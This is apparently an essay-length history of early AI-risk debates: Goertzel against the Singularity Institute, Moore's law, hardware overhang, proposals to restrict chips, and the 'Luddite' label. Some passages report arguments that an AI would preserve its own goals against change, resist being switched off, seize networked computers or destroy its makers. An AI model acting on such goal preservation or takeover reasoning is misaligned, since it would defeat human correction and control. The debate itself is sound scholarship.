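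Goertzel also objected that Omohundro's argument applied only to a population of separate AIs competing for resources. This seems wrong for goal preservation, because even an AI with no competitors would be less likely to achieve its current goal if it switched to another. His doubt that real minds follow explicit goals is a more fundamental objection, since an AI that does not consistently pursue a goal has no clear reason to protect it. The disagreement was factual, but neither man could test it in 2012.

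They also argued about the burden of proof. Goertzel recalled that in a 2010 guest lecture at Rutgers University, Anna Salamon of the Institute told his students that a superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its makers based it carefully on a theory of friendliness. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost never be friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like structure, raise it in a caring way and make it part of society. By his account, she then argued only that there was at least some risk and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had had much the same argument with Yudkowsky, Vassar, Emerson and others over the years.

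Goertzel was right that the argument about random minds does not prove Salamon's conclusion. It shows that friendly minds are a small fraction of possible minds, so builders who do not try to make one will fail to, but it does not show how likely builders are to succeed if they try. Yudkowsky made a better argument in his chapter, that careful builders can still teach a machine the wrong thing without noticing. This makes failure a serious possibility, but showing that it is "almost sure" would require further evidence about how often builders would make this mistake and how often people would fail to correct it.

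Goertzel asked the Institute to give up the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser said that the idea was a common view at the Institute but acknowledged that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write one for "whatever I end up believing" after working through the reasoning. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response".

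Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had already set out the basic case for expecting an intelligence explosion. They made the milder claim that an uncontrolled explosion *could* destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Goertzel found this almost too obvious to dispute, and complained that the Institute's people said far more extreme things in conversation.

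Some LessWrong readers thought the missing argument was simple. One wrote that a hard takeoff would quickly make an AI all-powerful and its goals permanent, and that the result would be horrible unless those goals included every value that matters to humans. The commenter added that the AI would have almost no chance of arriving at human values by itself. Goertzel had already rejected the argument's assumptions about takeoff and values, and the commenter did not defend them. Another reader, more sympathetic to Goertzel, thought people on LessWrong pictured an AGI as a computer program with a goal attached, while Goertzel pictured something partly like a person. This reader suggested that each side consider the kind of machine the other had in mind.

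Evidence could in principle settle several of their disagreements, such as how fast an AI can improve itself, whether its goals drift, and whether a weak system's good behaviour predicts a strong one's, but not what to do in the meantime. Goertzel thought that people who warned researchers their work would kill everyone had to show that this was likely, while his critics thought the researchers had to show that it was unlikely. This was the old dispute between the precautionary and proactionary principles, with a larger possible loss. Goertzel's rule prevents speculation alone from stopping useful work. The critics' rule guards against an irreversible mistake, but no researcher could satisfy a version that demanded complete certainty.

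Both men mostly discussed the extremes, where AGI is either almost sure to kill everyone or merely carries a risk above zero. But a person can favour a delay without believing that doom is nearly certain. By the calculation that counts only people now alive, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers a small risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk were 10 per cent, Goertzel would be right that the Scary Idea was false, but a year of research that cut the risk to 9 per cent would still be worth the wait. The case for delay therefore depended on how large the risk was and how much research could reduce it, and neither man gave a number for either.

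Goertzel said he would stop his work and do something else if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity, but other people's intuitions did not make him want to stop. He has continued to work on AGI. In October 2025 he responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, with a newsletter essay titled "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong". He still objects to drawing conclusions from the range of all possible minds, because people build and teach particular ones, and he wants AGI to develop in decentralised networks that no single company or government controls.

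## Whether faster computers were good news: the dispute over Moore's law

While Goertzel and the Singularity Institute argued about what AGI researchers should do, chip makers were making every AGI project cheaper, regardless of its safety plans. Most accelerationists took this as good news. Yudkowsky had too in 1996, but within a few years he saw it as setting a deadline for safety work.

### "Moore's Law is the enemy"

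Yudkowsky explained the change in "Why We Need Friendly AI", which seems to originate in a talk he gave to a Foresight Institute gathering in 2003. He argued that Moore's law steadily makes AI easier to build but not Friendly AI, because friendliness depends on understanding and "has nothing to do with hardware". A programmer with a slow computer has to know how intelligence works, since only an efficient design will run on it. With a fast enough computer, a programmer can blindly try huge numbers of designs and may end up with a working mind that nobody understands. Yudkowsky therefore thought that scarce computing power protected against people who experiment before they understand. He concluded that "Moore's Law is the enemy" because it was eroding that protection.

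He thought faster computers help only until they are just powerful enough for someone who knows exactly how to build an AI. After that, each doubling only allows people who know less to build one. If a perfect design needs one unit of computing power and a blind search needs a million, the gap is about 20 doublings. If power doubles every two years, humanity has 40 years in which only people who understand AI can build it, and if power doubles every year, it has 20. Slower progress in chips would give the theorists more time. But nobody knew how much computing power either approach needed, so nobody could tell whether this period was about to begin or end.

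The weakest part of Yudkowsky's argument is its assumption that faster hardware doesn't help make AGI friendly. Goertzel expected to learn how to make AGI safe by experimenting with early systems, and faster computers would let him run more experiments. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if researchers need a theory of safety before they build those systems.

### Whether to take the summer job

In June 2010 a student quoted Yudkowsky's text on LessWrong and asked for advice about a summer job he would probably soon be offered. A research group that modelled space weather wanted to adapt its simulation to run on graphics chips (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The group could then predict solar storms, which disrupt power grids and communications. Without him, the group would probably make the switch a year or two later. He hoped to work on Friendly AI within five to ten years,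 and the job would teach him useful skills. But he expected a successful project to make other people buy more graphics chips and so speed up Moore's law. His alternative was to spend the summer improving a computer algebra program.

Most replies told him to take the opportunity. One reader said any effect he could have on Moore's law was tiny compared with what he might contribute to Friendly AI, and likened him to a future environmental lobbyist who feels guilty about a paper cup. Another pointed out that the market for computer games was vastly larger than that for space weather models. A visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute suggested taking the money and giving much of it to work on existential risk. A less patient reader called attempts to slow Moore's law "the kind of foolishness that Eliezer seems to inspire in young people", though others doubted that Yudkowsky would have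 endorsed the idea. Another thought something was badly wrong if a fantasy about computers with magical powers could make someone refuse a real opportunity. The research group then said it had already filled its student places.

The readers were right about the job, since one student could hardly affect the demand for graphics chips. But the comparison with the paper cup implies that a lobbyist might achieve something. Nobody had shown that faster chips were good for the world, only that the student could not stop them. He had chosen the right technology to worry about, since graphics chips later became the main hardware for training AI.

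### Berglas's proposal to ban faster chips

Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, wanted to stop the whole industry. He finished the paper's ninth draft in January 2012. He expected that an AI able to program as well as people would improve itself very quickly, and he thought natural selection among such machines would favour whichever was best at "world domination". A machine needs no children or tribe, so he saw no reason for it to develop love or loyalty. He also doubted that anyone could switch it off, because criminals were already running programs on large networks of other people's computers, and even these unintelligent networks were very hard to eliminate.

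Berglas did not think a ban on AI software could work, because once the science was nearly complete, a small team of programmers anywhere could finish it. McGinnis used the same point against all restrictions, writing that people could develop strong AI in a garage. Berglas replied, in effect, that nobody can make an advanced chip in a garage, because it takes large teams, ultra-pure silicon and extremely precise machinery. He therefore proposed making faster chips illegal to deprive any AI of computing power. He cited nuclear fuel as a precedent. A bomb is relatively easy to make for anyone who has enough plutonium, but plutonium is hard to make and governments control it, and he asked whether people would welcome a safe, affordable car that ran on it.

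He thought there was little time left. Ordinary computers could understand speech almost as well as people, and he estimated that this task uses well over 0.01 per cent of the brain's volume. By that measure, a machine 10,000 times as fast as a desktop computer would be at least as powerful as a brain. He also estimated how much genetic information separates human intelligence from a chimpanzee's. Of the genome's 700 megabytes, he counted only the 1.5 per cent that encodes genes, the tenth of that which might affect intelligence, and the 1 per cent of that which differs between the species. This left about 0.01 megabytes, so he thought a few clever insights might suddenly be enough for AI. The number is less alarming than it looks, because it measures only the difference between two very similar brains, and nobody had a program that could do what a chimpanzee's brain does.

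Berglas estimated that 10,000 ordinary desktops together had the raw power of a brain, so freezing computer speeds would not be enough. Ideally, he wanted to weaken new processors and destroy existing ones. He suggested a processor running at 10 megahertz with one megabyte of memory, roughly equivalent to a 1990 desktop and about a thousand times weaker than the machines of his day. He thought it could run almost every useful program except games with elaborate graphics. An AI would need 10 million such machines instead of 10,000, and would lose a lot of time passing data between them.

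Berglas hoped for a delay of a few decades or centuries. He called Friendly AI "probably just wishful thinking", but said his ban would give people more time to work on it, so the Institute could have supported the ban without sharing his pessimism. It did not, because Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology required almost everyone's cooperation. Berglas knew the argument that intelligent machines are a natural next step in evolution and worth celebrating. He answered that he had two small daughters whom he loved, and that AI meant their death.

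### Hardware overhang

Berglas also wrote that slow computers rarely held back the AI research of his day. The real obstacle, he wrote, was that nobody knew how to write the software. If so, the longer programmers took to work this out, the better the computer the first to succeed would have. A hardware overhang is computing power already available beyond what AGI needs.

If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles ten times in 15 years, increasing by a factor of 1,024. If the software for the first AGI arrived 15 years after computers became powerful enough to run it, the AGI would have about a thousand times the computing power it needed. Its owners could run a thousand copies at once. If the program could use all the extra power for speed, a single copy could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. A computer that cost $1 billion when it was barely sufficient would also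 now cost about $1 million, which many companies and universities could afford.

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) called this a "computing overhang". They thought copies of the first AI could soon outnumber humans and might think thousands or millions of times faster. (At one doubling every 18 months, a millionfold overhang takes 30 years to build up.) Salamon (2011) gave the same reason for expecting a fairly rapid transition, and noted that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck.

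*Future technology* (Wood, 2011) describes a talk that Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave in London that April. Tallinn used the idea against Kurzweil's hope that people would gradually merge with their machines. He compared AI to a train approaching at several hundred kilometres an hour, which nobody can simply step onto. He thought the breakthrough might come as unexpectedly as Andrew Wiles's 1993 announcement that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He also thought the first AI would probably have far more computing power than it needed, and that it would find an internet of other computers it could take over.

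Slower progress in chips would reduce the overhang if it did not also delay the software. For example, if computing power doubles every 18 months, with sufficient hardware 15 years away and the software 30 years away, computers will be 1,024 times as powerful as necessary when the software arrives. If power instead doubles every three years, the hardware and software will both arrive in year 30, leaving no overhang. But if programmers need fast computers to discover the software, slower chips will delay both, and the overhang may not shrink at all.

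The price of hardware matters too, because it affects how many groups can try to build a superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an overhang is undesirable on balance, partly because it might let small or poorly funded teams succeed. Large, careful organisations could spend heavily on computers to build one first, but that might bring AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. The paper suggests that slowing hardware progress might be better, because the likely builders would then be few, visible and rich enough to pay for safety work.

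### Early and soft, or late and sharp

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford argued at a conference in Munich in October 2010 that an overhang can also be a reason to hurry. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), begins with the common forecast that computers with the power of a human brain will be cheap within several decades, that programmers will probably produce human-level AI within two decades of that, and that it will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics of this forecast usually attack the second step, because people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to program human-level AI.

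The day after the talk, Sandberg (2010) summarized the evidence in *Why early singularities are softer*. Faster computers had brought striking improvements in chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software had often brought larger ones. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet AI had improved far less. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year could probably not match 1,000 people working for ten.

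Shulman and Sandberg then asked what each side of that argument should expect after the first AGI. If hardware is the obstacle, someone will build AGI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. There will be little spare computing power for copies, so at first the intelligence explosion can grow only about as fast as Moore's law allows. If software is the obstacle, AGI will come later, when there is a large overhang of spare computing power, and the explosion may be sudden. Software optimists should therefore expect an early, gradual singularity, and pessimists should expect a late, sharp one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late, gradual one.

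Sandberg argues that sharp transitions are more dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and whoever moved first would gain so much that developers would be tempted to neglect safety. On this argument, the long wait for AGI that many cautious people hoped for would make its arrival worse if the delay came from a lack of ideas.

But an early AGI also leaves less time to prepare. In the example with the thousandfold overhang, suppose the software arrives as soon as the best available computer can run one human-level mind. If only Moore's law adds computing power, the world has a thousand such minds 15 years later. If the software arrives 15 years late, all thousand appear at once on that same date. The early arrival gives people 15 years of living with weak AGI, while the late one gives them 15 more years to prepare for it in theory.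 Goertzel would have chosen the early arrival, and the Institute probably the late one.

An early transition might not stay gradual either. The first version of a program is usually inefficient, and a few months of work might let the same computer run many copies. Governments and companies would also have good reason to spend much more on hardware once AGI existed, and the AGI itself could help design better programs and chips. Any of these could raise effective computing power as much in months as Moore's law does in years. Shulman and Sandberg's argument shows that a late AGI is likely to have an overhang, but it is weaker support for the claim that an early one won't.

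Sandberg offered few easy policies. He thought it would probably be very hard to speed up AI software deliberately, since someone would already have done it if it were easy. He also suggested preparing institutions for a late breakthrough, with incentives to limit arms races and "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law". But he saw little incentive to maintain such protections against something that seemed unlikely, and he doubted that anyone would want to slow Moore's law.

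He also suggested hurrying brain emulation by improving scanning technology and the relevant neuroscience. He expected emulation to depend mainly on powerful computers, so an early emulation might leave little overhang, and he thought it had an advantage over AI in friendliness. But if the neuroscience turned out to be the difficult part, emulation would arrive late and have its own overhang.

### How far better software can replace chips

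In Geordie Rose's factoring example, a 1977 home computer with modern methods beats a supercomputer with old ones. Yudkowsky took this to suggest that theory mattered more than chips. Wood quotes him as saying that for anything except a very easy AI problem, he would prefer an Apple II with modern theory to a Blue Gene with 1970s theory. This is consistent with his fear that Moore's law would produce computers strong enough to let people do without the theory.

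If better algorithms reduce the computing power that AGI needs, a limit on chips can only delay it. If Berglas's ban left the best computers a thousand times too weak, researchers could overcome it in about 20 years by halving the requirement every two years, or in about ten by halving it every year. The delay might still be worthwhile, but it would not last for the centuries that Berglas hoped for unless algorithms stopped improving.

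Research on algorithms may itself need large computers, however, because researchers have to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out when AI systems could cause explosive progress in software with a fixed stock of chips. The result depends on σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power in research. When σ is high, a laboratory with many clever AI researchers needs few experiments. When it is low, extra researchers are of little use without extra computers. Let φ measure how much past progress helps the next advance, and λ how strongly research effort affects progress. An explosion then requires:

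- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 if σ is exactly 1, where γ is the weight of computing power in research
- φ > 1 if σ is below 1

Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and γ is 0.5. The totals are 1.1, 0.8 and 0.5, so an explosion occurs only if σ is above 1. The last condition, which requires φ to be above 1, is very hard to meet. If it held, software progress could explode with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI, which has not happened. Whether chips can limit an intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody in 2010 was trying to estimate.

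Computers also have to run whatever the researchers design. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats chips and power as a limit on what anyone can deploy, even if the software could do more. In one illustration, a superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as the first AGI, and the effective supply grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. If the supply is already eight times what AGI needs when the software reaches AGI, hardware never limits the software. Without that margin, the hundredfold increase would take about two decades. The margin is a hardware overhang, and the example shows how even a modest one might remove most of the gradualness that Shulman and Sandberg expected.

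### Gwern on regulating chip factories

In 2012 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued on LessWrong that governments could limit progress in chips, which most people who had thought about it assumed was impossible. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, which he has since revised, he was mainly concerned with the order in which brain emulation and AGI would arrive. Emulation needs enormous computing power, and estimates range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second. A supercomputer might reach the lower figure by 2019 and the higher one only by 2111. AGI written from scratch might need far less if someone found efficient algorithms. Slower progress in hardware would therefore make AGI more likely to come before emulation, while slower progress in software would have the opposite effect.

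This was differential technological development applied to chips, but the policy it supported depended on one's view of emulation. Someone who feared emulations would want to regulate chip factories, while Sandberg, who thought early emulation might be safer, would have reason to oppose such regulation. Gwern said that the desirability of emulation was contentious and that he could not make the full case for slowing chips, but he set out to show that slowing them was feasible.

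Gwern argued that Moore's law's run of about 60 years did not show it was unstoppable, because nobody had tried to stop it. American governments had subsidised chip research during the Cold War because they considered it an advantage over the Soviet Union, and the countries that made chips had avoided major wars. He also gave examples of governments that had chosen to abandon impressive technology, such as Ming China's ocean voyages and Tokugawa Japan's firearms.

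Regulators would have few factories to watch. Gwern counted fewer than 14 companies doing most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty companies could make chips with features 130 nanometres wide, an old standard by 2012, but only five could make features of about 20 nanometres. A leading factory cost $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, so the cost doubled about every seven years, though some people in the industry had predicted a doubling every three or four. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, was planning a $26 billion factory, which was about the cost of the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars.

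Gwern thought the economics made it implausible that regulation would drive production into many small, hidden factories. Manufacturers improve quality and lower costs as they make more of a product, so small factories would produce worse and more expensive chips. Even if regulation did break up the industry, progress would slow down, which was the aim. This argument is strong for private companies, but a government could still pay for a large factory of its own, so the regulation would have to be global. The essay covers factories in much more detail than how rival governments would reach an agreement.

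Another objection came from a LessWrong reader, who thought people would pay ten times as much for computers if they had to, so the industry could afford to carry on. Gwern replied that such a rise would be catastrophic for data centres. He added that the most expensive Intel processor he could find cost about $1,050, which suggested that buyers had limits. AI companies have since paid tens of thousands of dollars for a single chip, so the reader was closer to right about what some buyers would pay.

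Another reader said that humanity needed better computers to fight disease and other threats. Gwern agreed that regulation would have wide effects, but said that cheap computing also helped people who wanted to make biological weapons. A third reader doubted that slower chips would change which technology came first, since they might simply delay both. This reader also thought it very optimistic to suppose that anyone could design a friendly AGI in the time gained. Gwern said he had never claimed it was that simple.

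He acknowledged that a limit on chips would keep computing expensive, which would especially hurt poor countries and makers of cheap devices. It would also slow economic growth, and he noted that poverty kills people. Accelerationists made the same complaint about delaying AI, but it applies more strongly to chips, because limiting them would also hold back computing in hospitals, farms and schools that has nothing to do with AGI.

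### Bostrom's verdict

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* concludes that faster progress in hardware is probably bad, at least for someone who gives future generations full weight. Machine intelligence would come sooner, and its builders could rely more on brute force and less on understanding, as Yudkowsky had warned. The hardware overhang would also be larger, which would leave less time to respond, make it harder to limit the hardware an AI could reach, and give small, careless projects a better chance.

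Bostrom saw one advantage in a faster intelligence explosion, which was that a single power would be more likely to end up in control. He thought a world of competing powers would probably be worse, though control by a single power helps only if that power has good goals. He also recognised that hardware had made the internet possible, and with it much of the research on AI risk, but he thought existing computers were probably good enough for such purposes. He still found speed attractive on the view that only people now alive count.

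Bostrom was less enthusiastic than Sandberg about hurrying brain emulation. He worried that people trying to copy a brain might learn just enough to build an AI that uses some of the brain's methods without being a copy. Sandberg had welcomed the possibility that emulation research would trigger AI, because the AI would come early and have less spare hardware. Bostrom thought this would probably be bad. Even if emulation succeeded, a second transition to AI might follow, and he was unsure whether the total risk would be lower. Since the two disagreed about such a basic effect, a government that chose which technology to hurry would be taking a considerable risk.

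The guide also reports objections from Kenzi Amodei, who agreed that Bostrom was probably right about hardware but thought he might be underestimating the dangers of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be very hard. If the hard step is still ahead of us, something may usually destroy civilisations at about humanity's stage. She did not think AI was the likely cause, since an AI that took over its planet would probably spread through space and be visible. Other dangers might therefore be worse than Bostrom assumed, which would make delay more dangerous. But an AI could destroy its makers and then stay on its planet, and the hard step may lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, so the absence of visible civilisations is weak evidence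 about how fast to build chips.

Amodei also distrusted the claim that the world already had enough computing power, since people in the 1800s probably thought they had enough machines. After 2014, people found important new uses for faster chips. The largest was AI itself, which gave both her and Bostrom some reason to feel vindicated.

### Chips as a lever after 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department limited exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It did so mainly out of concern about China's military, not to slow Moore's law. The limits were possible because the industry was as concentrated as Gwern had said, with a few companies in the United States and allied countries supplying the best chips and machines. The US government has since tightened the rules in some respects and relaxed them in others.

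Export controls restrict who gets the chips but let suppliers keep improving them. They may reduce the number of leading AI projects, which would please anyone who wants AI to be built by a few visible developers. But they also give China a strong reason to develop its own chip industry, and American companies a reason to exploit their lead. McGinnis, who wanted the United States to stay ahead, would have liked the policy more than Berglas would.

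Other rules use computing power to decide which AI systems need closer attention. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. Neither rule limited how much computing power developers could use. Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold over time, because newer models can reach the same ability with less computing power. If the amount needed halves every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take only 10²⁵ after a little more than three years.

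Yudkowsky also came to see chips as something governments could watch. Earlier, when Horgan asked him in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* what he would do with unlimited power, he doubted that any reasonable law could delay AI for long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he later called for governments to track all GPU sales and monitor every data centre, though he did not expect them to do it. By then developers were training the leading AI systems on thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, which inspectors could find far more easily than a programmer with a home computer.

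## Who was called a Luddite, and who was called an accelerationist

Anyone who called for slower development of chips or AI in these years could expect to be called a "Luddite". "Accelerationist", now a common word for their opponents, has a separate history in science fiction and critical theory, and few if any transhumanists used it in the late 2000s.

### From General Ludd to the bioLuddites

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 in the name of an imaginary General Ludd. According to an account in the journal boundary 2, they began breaking machines only after Parliament had ignored their appeals to protect their trades, and they targeted workshops whose owners had used new machines as an excuse to lower wages. The government sent troops against them and hanged many of the men it caught or transported them to penal colonies.

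By the late twentieth century most people remembered that the Luddites broke machines but had forgotten that wages were part of the dispute. The New Republic's *Neo-Luddism's Tech Skepticism* describes "Luddite" as so common an insult for anyone who questions new machines that most people assume it can't be anything else. But some people adopted the name. In 1990 the American writer Chellis Glendinning published a neo-Luddite manifesto that called for dismantling nuclear, chemical and genetic technologies, among others. Kirkpatrick Sale, who wrote a history of the original Luddites, smashed a computer on a New York stage in 1995. He also helped write the manifesto of a "Second Luddite Congress", which met in a Quaker hall in Ohio in April 1996.

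That manifesto rejected violence, which was necessary to distance it from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom the FBI had arrested ten days before the congress. His bombs had killed three people and injured 23 since 1978. He had also written a long attack on industrial society, and after 1995 anyone who criticised technology in general terms risked sounding like him.

Bill Joy quoted a passage by Kaczynski about machines taking over human decisions in his *Wired* essay of 2000. He called Kaczynski a Luddite but wrote that the label did not refute the argument. Joy had to deny being a Luddite himself, although he had spent his career building computers.

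In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association used the narrower term "bioLuddites" for opponents of human enhancement, including religious conservatives and left-wing environmentalists. Hughes thought that attitudes to changing the human body were becoming a political division that cut across left and right. People at the Singularity Institute who worried about AI were clearly on his side of it, because they hoped for longer lives, uploading and minds greater than human. When someone in the movement called these people Luddites, it was a new use of the word.

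### "The greater death that comes in the dust of time"

A programmer who posted on LessWrong as rwallace did so. He had set out his reasons two years earlier in *Why safety is not safe* (2009). The essay opens with a short story set in 3009, when people travel by horse and cart. A librarian has read that an earlier civilisation planned to build cities in the sky, and he wants to know what destroyed it. He finds no trace of a catastrophe and dies without an answer. Much later, the ageing sun makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans, and they die out.

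rwallace thought this a more realistic danger than a war or a rogue machine. His historical example was China, which in the early fifteenth century sent fleets under Admiral Zheng He as far as East Africa. By the sixteenth century the fleets were gone. The immediate cause was political, but historians still disagree about why China turned away from the sea, and rwallace counted the loss as greater than that from any of its plagues and famines. Other civilisations had always carried on when one faltered. He feared that globalisation would soon leave a single civilisation with nobody outside to replace it.

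He attributed people's neglect of this danger to evolution. Early humans who failed to notice a leopard or an enemy died, so people react strongly to violence. Noticing a slow decline would not have helped them, so people barely perceive one. He therefore expected any discussion of new technology to give too much weight to its dangers and too little to the harm of doing without it. He put the present harm at more than fifty million deaths a year, but his main reason for haste was that people might permanently lose the chance to leave the Earth.

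This is a more careful version of the fear Peter Thiel described at the Singularity Summit that October. Like most people who argue that a window is closing, rwallace had no evidence about when it would close. He acknowledged this and argued that ignorance was a reason to hurry. But the same ignorance applies to the danger from AI, so the essay gives no basis for deciding which risk to reduce first. Gwern later used the example of the same fleets to argue that restraint was possible.

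Some commenters on the essay went further than rwallace. One, asciilifeform, expected oil shortages to cause wars and social collapse, and wanted somebody to build an AGI first. He was sad that Yudkowsky, whose early writings he admired, had come to advocate "institutionalized caution". He compared work on Friendly AI to inventing the circuit breaker before discovering electricity, and blamed caution for the US Food and Drug Administration, which Yudkowsky had also criticised. Yudkowsky said that "Raised in Technophilia", which he had already written, was the complete reply to rwallace's essay.

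### The exchange of November 2011

The word "Luddism" came up in November 2011 in a LessWrong discussion of how far people should act on their beliefs. Luke Muehlhauser had described how I. J. Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion changed his life. He realised the idea followed from things he already believed, spent a week looking for counterarguments, then left his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley to work for the Singularity Institute. He wanted to know how other people could learn to follow a new belief through to its consequences.

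In *All of rwallace's Comments + Replies*, rwallace objected that people are safer when they do not act on some of their beliefs. His example was a man who believes he will go to heaven but still takes penicillin for pneumonia, and survives because he keeps the two beliefs apart. rwallace thought that people should not act on a belief in the intelligence explosion either. One reader replied that keeping such beliefs separate from action also helps the beliefs survive, because a believer never has to test heaven the way a driver tests whether a car will start.

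Another reader, Morendil, asked rwallace how the disaster he feared would come about. rwallace answered that there had been various kinds of Luddism before, but that this one was "particularly lethal" because it appealed to people who had been technophiles. He predicted that, at best, fewer people would be willing to work on real technological progress. At worst, he thought, regulation would end progress and humanity would waste whatever time it had left.

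Morendil found this vague. As far as Morendil could tell, the only progress the Institute opposed was AGI work done without explicit attention to friendliness, and it did not object to cheap energy, medicine, nanotechnology or better software engineering. Morendil added that if rwallace thought humanity needed AGI to survive, he already shared the essential parts of the Institute's worldview, and most people could not tell the two apart. Morendil thought the real Luddites of the day were groups like the music and publishing industries, which were fighting the free copying of files.

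rwallace conceded part of this. He agreed about the music and publishing industries, and even considered the abuse of intellectual property law a bigger threat than the idea of the Singularity. He also said that he would think much better of the Institute if it officially took the position Morendil described. But he had seen people connected with it say otherwise.

He had grounds for this. Morendil had cited the blog of Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Institute, as evidence that its people welcomed nanotechnology. A reply that seems to be by Anissimov called nanotechnology in human hands a bad idea and said it would be nothing but a disaster without a friendly superintelligence. The writer discussed the subject mainly to attract readers who thought it important. Morendil also quoted an old message in which Yudkowsky said that solving nanotechnology first would probably make the AI problem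 much worse. Like Bostrom's, this argument was about which technology should come first, but for anyone who worked on nanotechnology it amounted to opposition. The Institute's supporters therefore objected to at least two lines of research, not just the one Morendil had counted.

### Whether the charge was fair

In its modern sense of someone generally hostile to technology, "Luddite" did not fit the Institute's members, because they wanted a superintelligence, which would be the most powerful technology of all. rwallace's charge is stronger if it refers to the original Luddites, who also objected to particular machines in particular places. But they used force to defend their wages against a loss they had already suffered, while the Institute based its case on a prediction, tried to persuade people, and did research.

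Philosophers had also defended Luddism as a reasoned position. Lyons (1979), in *Are Luddites Confused?*, argued that people will probably misuse powerful technologies because "know-how" tends to run ahead of "know-whether", the judgement about whether to do something. He thought that societies and natural systems would be unable to adjust to fast changes made with limited foresight, and that giving fallible humans more power was therefore dangerous.

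Yudkowsky would have accepted much of this about AGI, since he too feared builders whose skill exceeded their understanding, but he hoped to build a machine whose judgement was better than its makers'. Joy was closer to Lyons, since he wanted people not to pursue some kinds of knowledge. The word "Luddite" fits Anthony Berglas best, because he was one of the few people in this dispute who wanted to destroy machines. He proposed laws under which governments would destroy existing processors.

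rwallace had a more practical argument, too. In an undated comment opposing a pause in AI, he wrote that there are "no small pauses in progress", because political movements cannot be switched on and off like a light bulb. He also thought a serious attempt to stop AI would end up stopping computers. If he was right, a person who asks for one narrow restriction helps to bring about a broad and permanent one, and has the effect of a Luddite without the intention.

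History gives him some support. In the United States, construction of nuclear power plants slowed drastically after the 1970s and did not recover for decades, although few of the plants' critics had asked for such a lasting slowdown. Genetic engineering is a clear counterexample. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Most of the work resumed soon after participants at the 1975 Asilomar meeting agreed on precautions, and genetic engineering then grew into a large industry.

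The biologists had an advantage because they controlled their own laboratories and could say what would end the pause. A halt to AI would be harder to keep limited if its supporters could not say what proof of safety would satisfy them, or if they followed Yudkowsky in calling Moore's law the enemy, which widens the objection from one kind of program to nearly all computing. rwallace's warning therefore applied more strongly to people who wanted to slow progress in chips than to those who only wanted AGI researchers to work on safety first.

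A commenter on *Why safety is not safe* brought up Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and whom nobody would call a Luddite. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish a measurement of how few neutrons pure graphite absorbs, but Szilard took the result's power seriously and wanted to keep it secret. Germany's physicists wrongly decided that graphite would not work in a reactor and relied on heavy water, which the Allies then kept them from getting. Szilard's example supports secrecy better than delay, however, since he and Fermi went on to build a reactor as fast as they could.

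In another later argument, rwallace said that nobody can design AI entirely in advance, because programmers do not succeed at any complex software that way. This makes the disagreement look like one about engineering. A reader called SarahNibs answered by comparing two methods, using invented numbers. The first has a 1 per cent chance of producing a good AI and kills nobody. The second has a 10 per cent chance if people live to complete it, but a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone first. The second succeeds only 0.5 per cent of the time, so the first is safer and twice as likely to succeed. rwallace replied that designing an AI by "armchair thought" had no chance. If so, only the second method can succeed, though someone might still refuse to use it at those odds.

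In this example, both of them wanted a working AI but disagreed about a probability. Readers had made much the same point in 2009. One wrote that the dispute with rwallace depended on the relative risks of stagnation and sudden takeoff, and that people should try to estimate these risks instead of joining a "pro-safety" or "pro-technology" side. Calling someone a Luddite makes the risks harder to estimate, because it treats a disagreement about them as one about loyalty to progress.

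The insult remained in use outside the movement. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to people who had warned of an AI catastrophe.

### "Accelerationist" before it meant AI enthusiasts

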